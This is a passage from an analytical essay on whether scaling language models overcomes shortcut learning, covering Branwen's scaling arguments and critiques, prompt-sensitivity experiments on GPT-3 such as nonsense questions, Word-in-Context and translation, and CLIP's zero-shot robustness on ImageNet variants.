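Branwen also says that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asks what a further 30% reduction would bring. The two figures appear to be in different units, because he converts GPT-2's score with base-2 logarithms but takes his GPT-3 formula from earlier scaling work that used natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss would be about 2.3, and GPT-3's would be about a quarter lower. A further 30% reduction would then be proportionally larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

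Branwen answers "I don't know" to the question of what larger models would learn, and adds that he knows of nobody who does. In an online discussion in late 2021, he complained that nobody can tell from a smooth curve of falling loss which abilities will appear or when. He suspected the curve was smooth only because it averaged over hundreds or thousands of separate, sudden gains. In his May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he wrote that a GPT model memorises an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes "worthwhile", since reasoning only occasionally helps predict the next word. If so, loss can fall for a long time while a model still lacks the general solution.

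That leaves human-level loss as the only fixed reference point. Branwen asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts every string as well as a person does. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured how well people predict in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They asked 60 people to guess each next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages from the web. People guessed right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. To estimate human loss indirectly, a second experiment had 54 people judge which of two candidate tokens was likelier. People again did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large.

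Models that made obvious blunders already had a lower average loss than people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who were not used to tokens, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may win because they store more general knowledge, and that winning does not rule out poor planning. Branwen's "every string" is a much stronger condition than a good average, but his table and forecasts use the average. He estimated that GPT-3 had about twice a person's error and would need some 2.2 million times more computing power to match a person. He noted that one of the human figures behind that estimate came from an extrapolation, which Shlegeris and colleagues rejected.

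### Whether ability grows fast enough

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote the most detailed reply to Branwen, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The blogger had read tens of thousands of samples from GPT models, many of them written by a bot the blogger ran on Tumblr. nostalgebraist drafted the reply in July and posted it unfinished in November, with notes withdrawing some of its claims.

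nostalgebraist grants most of the argument. Loss will keep falling as developers add data and computing power. It might fall all the way to the true randomness of text, and a model that had captured every pattern in the text would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement is over whether ability grows fast enough along the way to matter. The abilities people care about might all lie in the last sliver of loss, in a difference too small to tell from sampling noise. This turns Branwen's point about the last bits against him. If reasoning is worth so little to prediction, and each further gain costs more than the one before, training might never get that far.

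The argument then depends on whether GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought the evidence was poor. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 had abilities that prompting failed to bring out, or the extra size had added little. Branwen, who holds that a failed prompt proves little, would choose the first explanation. nostalgebraist thought nobody knew which was right, but later conceded in a note that a method from March 2021 could test GPT models more fairly.

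From reading samples, nostalgebraist had the impression that larger models went longer before writing something absurd, but that the absurdities were no milder. In one GPT-3 summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing. nostalgebraist also questioned a report from OpenAI that small models identify every president as George Washington. Given a list of presidents to continue, the smaller GPT-2 models often had the right name among their top ten predictions even when it wasn't the first, so knowledge that seemed to appear suddenly had been growing gradually.

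The post originally said that abilities hardly ever appear suddenly. A note added in November mentions early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which two of four example tasks improved sharply at around 100 billion parameters. A commenter called janus explained how steady progress can produce such jumps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the power of 100:

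- at 90% per step, 0.003%;
- at 99% per step, 37%;
- at 99.9% per step, 90%.

This weakens nostalgebraist's case, because a slight improvement in prediction can make a useless model useful. It also gives Branwen reason for caution, because a sudden rise in a score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has replaced a shortcut with a general rule.

nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. That was wrong, as later models' work in programming and mathematics makes plain. Their developers also used other kinds of training, so this success does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

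Another sceptical post, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022), questions whether training would find the general solution even if it were the best one. Infinitely many functions fit any dataset equally well but work differently inside. The post cites an experiment by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They trained a small network that could in principle represent the rules exactly on over a million examples. The network never learned the rules exactly and could not predict even two steps ahead. Networks with many more weights than the task required did better, which supports Branwen's claim about size.

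Commenters replied that networks must have some preference for simple functions, because they do well on unseen test data. That is true, but shortcuts also do well on unseen data from the same source as the training data, and a preference for simplicity may even favour them.

### Shortcuts that hold across the corpus

Branwen's argument works best against rules that often fail in the corpus. The nurse example from the discussion of GPT-3 shows what happens with a rule that rarely fails. Suppose the right pronoun for a nurse is "she" in a share q of sentences. A model that goes only by the occupation, and gives "she" probability q, has an average loss per pronoun of

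H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

A model that works out the pronoun from the rest of the text has a loss of zero, assuming the text settles the matter. H(q) is therefore the most that a model can gain by dropping the shortcut. In a sentence as long as the one about Janelle, the gains would be:

| Share of nurses called "she" | Gain per pronoun (bits) | Gain per character (bits) |
|---|---|---|
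| 50% | 1.00 | 0.0137 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.0039 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.0011 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A model gains less by giving up a more reliable shortcut, and it gains nothing if the shortcut never fails in the corpus. More text of the same kind would contain more male nurses to learn from, but they would account for the same share of the average loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) similarly argues from a causal diagram that if the way people select text links an irrelevant feature to the answer, a model trained on that text will learn the link. This conclusion follows from the assumed diagram, not from measuring a corpus.

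Branwen could reasonably answer that a model doesn't learn pronouns only from sentences about nurses. Working out who "she" refers to helps in millions of sentences about teachers, sisters and queens, so the model will learn the skill anyway and could apply it to nurses. But having a skill doesn't guarantee using it where a shortcut is also available, and one of the studies he cites separates the two.

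### Learning a feature and preferring it

Branwen's essay names none of the three founding studies of the shortcut objection. The closest it comes is a reference to *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of how language models choose between grammar and surface features. Branwen cites it as evidence that models move beyond superficial correlations as their data grows. The study starts from the HANS paper's finding that models can represent grammar and still fall back on surface rules.

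Warstadt and colleagues compared 13 versions of RoBERTa. They pretrained 12 themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, whose training text they estimated at 30 billion words. They fine-tuned every model on 20 classification tasks that either of two rules could solve. In one task, the sentences labelled 1 all had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the sentences labelled 0 had neither. A model could label every training example correctly by learning either the grammatical rule about the verb or the surface rule about "the". The test sentences had only one of the two features, so a model's labels showed which rule it had learned.

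In control tasks, where only one rule fitted, most models did almost perfectly. Even those with little pretraining could generally recognise the grammatical features, although two of the four took about 100 million words. When both rules fitted, every model pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer clearly favoured the surface rule. RoBERTa-base favoured the grammatical rule overall but still used the surface rule much of the time.

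Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few training examples with ones that broke the surface rule, and looked for the point where the models began to switch to grammar:

| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples needed, as a share of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% (the switch was never complete) |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
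| About 30 billion | Already partway through the switch with none |

This supports Branwen on the direction of change, because more pretraining made models more likely to use the deeper rule. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the" even when that word perfectly predicted the label.

The result fits Branwen's account less well. He describes abstract sub-models outperforming superficial ones and replacing them. Here, models had learned the grammatical features long before they preferred them, and most of the extra text went into changing that preference. The preference also varied with the surface feature. The models relied little on sentence length but heavily on whether a sentence was capitalized like a title.

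The study also does not establish exactly how much text is required. No model was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, and RoBERTa-base was trained on news and web pages as well as the encyclopedia articles and books used for the others. The grammatical features tested were simple, and Warstadt and colleagues expected that inference, which also requires knowledge of meaning and the world, would need more data.

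### Sentence structure as a shortcut

Newer models are pretrained on far more text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pretraining on 3 trillion tokens protected OLMo-2, a family of openly available models, from a new shortcut based on syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. The question "Where is Paris located?" has the same template as the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and a trained model answered "France" to both.

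They fine-tuned OLMo-2 on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia, giving each subject area its own sentence structure. Facts about countries might all take one form and facts about artistic genres another. The wording was neutral, along the lines of "X has an association with Y", so the structure should not have affected the answer. They then tested the models on the same facts in the original wording, in changed wording, and in the structure of another subject area. The accuracies below are for the versions of OLMo-2 that had already been trained to follow instructions:

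| Model size | Original wording | Key words replaced by antonyms | Paraphrase with a new structure | Another area's structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning of key words hardly changed the answers, but using a structure from another area cut accuracy by about half. Larger models handled paraphrases better, yet the largest lost the most accuracy when the structure came from another area. Replacing key words with random ones cut accuracy to 24% or less, so the models were not relying on structure alone.

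The result partly supports Branwen's reply and partly counts against it. The models learned the shortcut from narrow fine-tuning data in which structure and subject always matched, and his argument predicts trouble with data like that. But the general ability they had learned in pretraining, on 3 trillion tokens of varied text, did not stop fine-tuning from tying facts to the form of a sentence, and neither did greater size.

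Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in FlanV2, a broad collection of instruction data that presents each task in a fixed set of templates. They tested whether models could still judge the sentiment of a tweet when synonyms replaced words in the instructions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which had been trained on this data, was 85% accurate with templates they classed as belonging to the task and 48% accurate with the others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 33%.

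These figures are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. The researchers assigned a template to the task if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so the other group contained templates the model had already failed. Any model sensitive to wording would show some drop. By their own criteria, a model relying on sentence structure should also do well on its familiar templates when antonyms or random words replace the key words, but OLMo-2 scored only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words. They could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama-4 had been trained on FlanV2, and they did not test reasoning models. Neither experiment examined shortcuts learned from raw pretraining text, where Branwen's argument would apply most directly.

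## Gwern Branwen argues that a failed prompt proves little

Branwen's case for scaling relied on GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from a prompt, and nostalgebraist had objected that on most tasks it did no better than a much smaller fine-tuned model. Branwen answered disappointing scores in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction*, a collection of the model's poems and stories that he began in June 2020 and kept expanding. He wrote there that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", so "the question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." A wrong answer may only show that someone wrote a bad prompt.

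Branwen started from the fact that GPT-3 continues text. A short question could come from an exam, a joke book or a children's story, and if the model treats it as the start of a joke, a silly answer is a good continuation. He blamed most failures on either a badly written prompt, the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, the way it divides words into tokens (which hides their spelling), or the randomness with which it picks each next token. He would consider that a language model could not do the task only after ruling these out. Arram Sabeti, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), likewise wrote that a failure only proves "that your prompt didn't work".

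Geirhos and colleagues had warned against crediting a model with an ability because of a high score. Branwen was warning against the opposite mistake.

### Horses, toasters and nonsense

The failures Branwen was answering came mostly from blogs. In *All your questions answered* (2020), a post on her blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane asked GPT-3 how many legs a horse has, with nothing else in the prompt. Nine of ten answers gave the right number, though often oddly (one added that the horse's nose doesn't count as a leg). When she asked how many eyes a horse has, only one answer in ten was right. She then lowered the randomness until the answer stopped changing, and the answer was four eyes. Shane noticed that the model sometimes seemed to respond as if she had asked for jokes.

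Kevin Lacker used a fuller prompt in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). The prompt, OpenAI's standard one for questions and answers, began with five factual questions and their correct answers. GPT-3 then answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight. This supports Branwen's argument, since a model that can answer correctly about giraffes can probably do the same for horses.

Lacker also asked GPT-3 five questions about which of two objects is heavier, and it got four right. It wrongly said that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Branwen suggested that more questions and better settings might fix this. But GPT-3 chose the object named second every time, so a model that always picked the second object would have given the same answers. Five questions can't establish that GPT-3 was doing this, but the possibility makes both the four correct answers and the error weak evidence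 of what it knew.

The best-known failures were answers to nonsense questions. When Lacker tested GPT-3, it answered that the sun has one eye and that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that the prompt had not given the model the option of objecting. He added an introduction telling it to answer normal questions and to respond "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense. With these additions, GPT-3 began to object to nonsense questions.

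Sabeti tested a longer version of this prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of the sensible questions it rejected were unanswerable, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on a particular day. The prompt showed that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense, but it also gave the model a shortcut. GPT-3 rejected a question about how a hard drive works, and Sabeti noticed that every example in his prompt beginning with "How" was nonsense. When he added two sensible "How" questions, the model answered correctly, and he counted the item as a success. It still rejected sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii, which resembled another of his nonsense examples.

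The argument resumed in June 2022, after Douglas Hofstadter published a similar set of absurd answers in *The Economist*. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, showed that telling GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real" fixed many of them. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. (He and Gary Marcus had earlier written 157 tests of GPT-3, which Douglas Summers-Stay ran in August 2020 because they had no access to the model.) Davis wrote new questions, allowed "I don't know" as a third answer, and published every result. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to the meaningful question of whether there are as many muses as planets, and said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged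 that it did better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart but was not reliable.

A commenter on the LessWrong post explained why the new prompt made the task easier. Suppose GPT-3 normally gives a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and the warning raises this to 1 in 3. To reach 80%, it then needs evidence that is 8 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. Without the warning, the evidence would have to be about 40,000 times more likely. A crude cue, such as two words that seldom occur together, could supply the smaller amount. The commenter's figures are guesses, but the point holds for any prompt that indicates what kind of problem to expect.

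Another commenter reported that ChatGPT, released that November, handled the questions without any special instruction. Branwen had therefore been right to expect that the failures were not a lasting limit on language models, although OpenAI had given ChatGPT further training and not just a better prompt.

### The Word-in-Context figure

Branwen also gave an example from a standard benchmark, Word-in-Context (WiC). The task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "admit" in "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". Half the answers are yes, so guessing scores 50%. Brown and colleagues reported 49.4% for GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt. Branwen wrote that better prompting raises the score above 70%.

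His link for that figure leads to a wiki of GPT-3 prompts, where an engineer had posted a method in 2020. Code from a run on 1 August 2020 splits the task into three steps:

1. GPT-3 reads ten sentences, each with a synonym for one of its words, and supplies a synonym for the target word in the first test sentence.
2. It does the same for the second sentence, with its first answer still in the prompt.
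3. It reads eight pairs of synonyms labelled as the same or different in meaning, and then judges its own pair.

This method got 442 of 638 questions right, or 69.3%. It scored 71.6% on nouns and 65.4% on verbs, so "above 70%" is true of the nouns but not of the whole set. The improvement over guessing is still real, since someone guessing would average 319 right and very rarely get more than 350. GPT-3 also didn't just favour one answer, since it got 71% of the "same" pairs and 67% of the "different" ones right.

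Notes in the code mention an earlier score of 67.2%, which suggests that the engineer adjusted the method after seeing results on the same questions. If so, 69.3% is slightly too high. The GPT-3 paper's score also came from a separate set of test questions.

The engineer's company, HyperWrite, later repeated the experiment with a simpler prompt that asked for both meanings and the verdict in one go. Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, gives the results for the original GPT-3 ("Davinci") and three successors, with ten solved examples laid out in three different ways:

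| Model | Plain text | JSON (a data format) | Imitation computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci (2020) | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| text-davinci-001 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| text-davinci-002 | 39% | 63% | 65% |
| text-davinci-003 | 68% | 69% | 67% |

The original model beat chance again, but by less than in 2020. Brockman warns that OpenAI may have trained the later models on the test questions, which would explain some of their improvement. The third row is the most informative because the same model scored well below or well above chance depending on the layout of the examples.

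WiC is a good example for Branwen, because anyone who concluded from a score of 49.4% that GPT-3 could not tell word senses apart would have been wrong. But the engineer did part of the work by seeing that the task could be split into naming two meanings and comparing them, and GPT-3 then carried out those steps. With no solved examples, the original model scored 47% even when the prompt asked for the meanings first.

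### A translation prompt with no examples

Branwen later added a result from *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), in which Reynolds and McDonell argued that the examples in a few-shot prompt often don't teach the model anything. Ten sentences are too few to learn French from, so a model that translates well after reading ten must already have had the ability. In their view, the examples only select which of its existing skills the model uses, and a clear description might do that just as well.

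They tested this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. The "colon" prompt had only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, and the French sentence. Another prompt said that a masterful translator was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one:

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
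|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The colon prompt with no examples beat the ten-example prompt by more than five points on Curie but lost to it by 1.6 on Babbage. The masterful translator prompt beat the ten-example prompt on both models. Adding one example to the colon prompt made it perform worse, apparently because the models treated the example as the start of a story and continued it.

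Branwen describes the ten-example prompt as the one that Brown and colleagues used, but it is Reynolds and McDonell's reconstruction. The GPT-3 paper's best scores, 36.4 and 38.3, came from prompts with 64 examples and were higher than anything in the table. Reynolds and McDonell took the models behind those scores to be the same size as Babbage and Curie, but later estimates suggest that Babbage and Curie were smaller, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable. The experiment covers one task and leaves out the full-size GPT-3, but it does show that the GPT-3 paper's zero-shot format badly understated what these models could do, as Branwen's argument requires.

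### What a failure shows, and what a success shows

Branwen is asking how accurately a model can perform a task when given the best possible prompt. Low accuracy with one prompt is weak evidence of low accuracy with the best one, so he is right that nobody should conclude from a single failure that the model can't do the task.

The shortcut objection concerns how far A(p) falls when the conditions change. A model can have a high maximum and still fail often, as text-davinci-002 did on WiC. Branwen compares such failures to people doing badly on tests because they are bored or misunderstand the instructions, and to the roughly 4% who will tell a pollster that lizard people rule the earth. The comparison is a fair defence of the claim that the ability exists, but a model's users still need to know how often it fails, just as an employer would want to know how often a worker misunderstands instructions.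 Warstadt and colleagues had found a gap between having an ability and using it in RoBERTa, which could recognise grammatical features long before it preferred them to surface ones. McCoy and colleagues likewise claimed only that BERT usually didn't use word order, not that it couldn't.

The other half of Branwen's slogan, that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge, needs more qualification than he gives it. One correct answer may be luck, and several may come from a shortcut, as the toaster questions illustrate. Trying many prompts makes a lucky result more likely. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right. With 50 prompts that each produce independent guesses, the chance that at least one reaches 14 is about 95%. A researcher who reports only that prompt will seem to have found an ability. WiC has enough questions (638) to avoid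 this problem, but many of the demonstrations people shared in 2020 had only a handful.

The LessWrong post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* (2020) pointed out that GPT-3 users retried prompts until they got a good answer and then shared only the good ones. One commenter replied that bad prompting was the bigger bias, since it could make a model fail almost every time at something it could do, and that critics liked sharing failures even more. Both biases are real, and they don't cancel out. Another commenter suggested writing down an exact prompting procedure and having several people measure how often it works.

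Nobody can try every prompt, so someone defending the claim that "some prompt works" can always answer a failure by saying that nobody has found the right one yet. The claim becomes testable if researchers agree beforehand on how many prompts to try, choose the best using one set of questions, and score it on questions that nobody has used.

Branwen did treat one failure as informative. He gave GPT-3 strings of binary digits and asked whether the number of 1s was odd or even. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers stayed almost equal however many examples he added. This is better evidence of inability than a wrong answer, because a model with some ability at the task would have given the correct answer a higher probability. Even so, another user later got nearly correct results by having GPT-3 work through the digits in steps.

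### Misleading prompts that work

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick (a co-author of the HANS paper) raised a different doubt, about whether a model that scores higher with a better prompt has understood the better instructions. To test this, they wrote more than 30 prompts for natural language inference. Some described the task properly, some were irrelevant, and some were misleading, such as one asking whether the text was sports news.

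Given a few training examples, even models as large as GPT-3 learned about as quickly from many of the irrelevant and misleading prompts as from the good ones. Models trained to follow instructions often did well with misleading prompts even without examples. The choice of answer words mattered much more. Models learned far more slowly when "no" had to mean that the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" that it didn't.

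These results don't contradict Branwen's claim about presence. If anything, a model that does inference well despite a misleading prompt can do it under more conditions than he requires. But the results do undermine his explanation of why prompts work, that GPT-3 grasps the described task much as a person would. They also suggest a control that the 2020 demonstrations lacked. To show that "yo be real" worked because of what the instructions meant, Sabeti would have had to run the same examples under irrelevant or misleading instructions and find that the model did worse. The comparison is limited because Webson and Pavlick mostly updated the models' weights on the examples, whereas Branwen only changed the prompt.

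Branwen kept adding research to his page for years, including papers on how much a good prompt is worth and how to find one automatically. He did not cite Webson and Pavlick's study there. The closest thing to a reply was in the 2022 LessWrong discussion, where a commenter reran some failed questions, had GPT-3 generate 20 answers to each, and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Most of the answers improved, and the commenter concluded that "the capability is there". This repeats Branwen's original argument and does not explain how the model distinguished between the questions.

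## OpenAI says a zero-shot image classifier cannot cheat

Branwen argued that a prompted model's low scores may understate its ability. OpenAI's January 2021 post *CLIP* argued that high scores may overstate a model's ability. Image classifiers often matched people on a benchmark but did far worse on other images. OpenAI conjectured that these models "cheat", like a student who passes an exam by studying only past years' questions. It wrote that CLIP "can't 'cheat' in this manner", because it can be tested on a benchmark without being trained on it first. This is the plainest statement by a lab of the argument that models avoid dataset artifacts when they aren't trained for a specific task.

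CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images collected from the internet with their accompanying text. At each training step, CLIP receives N images and their N texts, which form N² possible pairs. Training makes the two lists more similar for the N true pairs and less similar for the other N² − N. To sort pictures of dogs and cats, a user supplies the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" instead of labelled examples, and CLIP picks the text whose list is more similar to the picture's.

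Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) argued in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only in data it never trained on. They acknowledged in a footnote that it can still exploit correlations shared by the pretraining and test data, an exception the GPT-3 paper had also made.

### Measuring robustness on versions of ImageNet

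They tested this with ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 categories with 1.28 million labelled training photographs, and seven other sets of pictures showing the same kinds of object. Raw accuracy on the other sets would be a poor measure, because a model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on them too. Rohan Taori and others had proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is accuracy on the new set beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

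ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new set, and β is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet-trained models.

The table compares the best CLIP model with ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. The last column shows how CLIP's accuracy changed after the researchers adapted it to ImageNet.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Change after adapting CLIP |
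|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected by nearly the same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles on random backgrounds | 32.6% | 72.3% | −3.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | −2.8 |
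| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier ResNet got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | −1.9 |

If ResNet-101 is typical of models that score 76.2% on ImageNet, then β(76.2), the accuracy expected of such models on ObjectNet, is 32.6%. CLIP scores 72.3% on ObjectNet, so its effective robustness there would be 72.3 − 32.6 = 39.7 points. The other two sets, Youtube-BB and ImageNet-Vid, come from video.

The "up to 75%" in OpenAI's post refers to the reduction in the gap between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the seven other sets. If an ordinary model scores 80% on ImageNet and averages 50% on the others, the gap is 30 points. A model with the same ImageNet score that closed 75% of that gap would average 72.5% on the others. The largest reduction among the CLIP models was 75%, hence "up to".

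Including ImageNet-A makes the comparison somewhat unfair to ResNet-101, because the dataset contains only pictures that a similar model, ResNet-50, misclassified. But CLIP's lead averages 33 points on the other four datasets in the table.

### Adapting CLIP to ImageNet

If benchmark training inflates scores, training CLIP on ImageNet should raise its ImageNet score without improving its object recognition elsewhere. Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image features, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. This is milder than fine-tuning because CLIP's own weights stay fixed.

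Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there by 9.2 points to 85.4%, an improvement that had taken the field about three years, while its average accuracy on the seven other sets fell slightly. The only large gain outside ImageNet was on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure. Almost all of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared, mainly because its accuracy elsewhere did not rise as expected for a model with 85.4% on ImageNet. The adapted CLIP was not much worse at recognising objects in sketches or on odd backgrounds, but its ImageNet score had become a worse guide to its accuracy on them, which is what OpenAI meant by cheating.

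Fitting a classifier to just 16 labelled examples of each category had some of the same effect. It matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) also reports a significant drop in effective robustness after fitting CLIP to ImageNet, measured on groups of pictures chosen for whether they contain each category's common spurious cues.

Radford and colleagues made more cautious claims than the post. They wrote that they did not know whether the 9.2 points came mainly from exploiting spurious correlations. They also wrote that CLIP's advantage did not prove that training on ImageNet causes the robustness gap, since CLIP also differed from ordinary classifiers in its data and its use of language. CLIP's design was not fully independent of the benchmarks either, because the researchers had repeatedly checked its scores on full validation sets, often with thousands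 of labelled examples, while deciding how to build it.

Some test images were also in the pretraining data. Across 35 datasets the median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, although the researchers could not check how many duplicates their detector had missed. Wang, Jia and colleagues think overlap may explain part of the robustness (*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, 2024).

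### Where the robustness came from

OpenAI conceded that zero-shot CLIP read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, an old dataset, correctly, fewer than a simple classifier working directly on the pixels. The researchers searched the pretraining data and found almost nothing resembling MNIST. They concluded that CLIP does little about the underlying problem of brittle generalisation. Instead, it relies on the assumption that its training data is so large and varied that every test will resemble something in it, which they called "a naive assumption". On this account, CLIP could recognise a sketch of a banana because the web is full of captioned sketches.

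*Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car* (Gal, 2021) argues that CLIP learns to ignore whatever people leave out of their captions. If people caption both a photograph and a drawing of a banana "a banana", CLIP learns that the medium doesn't matter. But if drivers caption their dashboard pictures "a black car in front of me" whether the traffic light is red or green, CLIP also learns that the colour of the light doesn't matter. Gal reports that CLIP did very badly at telling red lights from green ones. He later added that real captions vary more than this, so the example simplifies what CLIP learns.

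Fang and colleagues then tested five possible causes of the robustness: the amount of training data, its source, the use of captions in training, the use of prompts in testing, and the objective of matching pairs. Earlier work had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against the amount of data as the cause.

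To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the pictures with their captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Trying more than a hundred prompt variations did not help, nor did training on ImageNet with related objectives.

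The source of the pictures affected robustness. Fang and colleagues pretrained a model on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, using only the images. They then trained it to classify, using the ImageNet category names that appeared in captions as labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with full captions. It was nearly as robust as CLIP even though they had trained it for exactly the ImageNet categories.

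So supervised training on a fixed list of categories does not by itself make a model fragile. This result fits OpenAI's claim in one respect, since this model had not trained on ImageNet's pictures either. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to more diverse data. Their experiments show that the source of the data matters, but they compared whole datasets and did not vary diversity separately.

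### Shortcuts shared with the pretraining data

None of the seven ImageNet variants targets a known shortcut, but Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures by Sagawa and colleagues, does. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds against water and 70.1% against land. CLIP had never trained on the dataset, but waterbirds usually appear near water in web pictures too.

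*Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared zero-shot models with conventionally trained ones on four datasets, each with a known misleading feature. It used CLIP for images and Llama-2, a Meta language model, for text. The group a model classifies least accurately is usually one where the misleading feature suggests the wrong label.

| Dataset | Misleading feature | Zero-shot: average | Zero-shot: worst group | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group |
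|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 92.0% | 59.4% | 98.8% | 70.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | Hair colour | 81.1% | 77.7% | 95.0% | 54.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Social group mentioned | 85.8% | 59.3% | 92.4% | 61.4% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 84.8% | 76.5% | 87.7% | 67.3% |

Setlur and colleagues conclude that zero-shot models are no better than ordinary training when the shift is a spurious correlation, but their figures are mixed. On the worst group, zero-shot models did worse in two datasets but better by 23 points on CelebA and by 9 on MultiNLI. The comparison on the two text datasets favours zero-shot testing, because it used Llama-2, a much larger model than the RoBERTa used for ordinary training. The results do show that a model never trained on a dataset can still have a large gap between its average and worst-group performance, as on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

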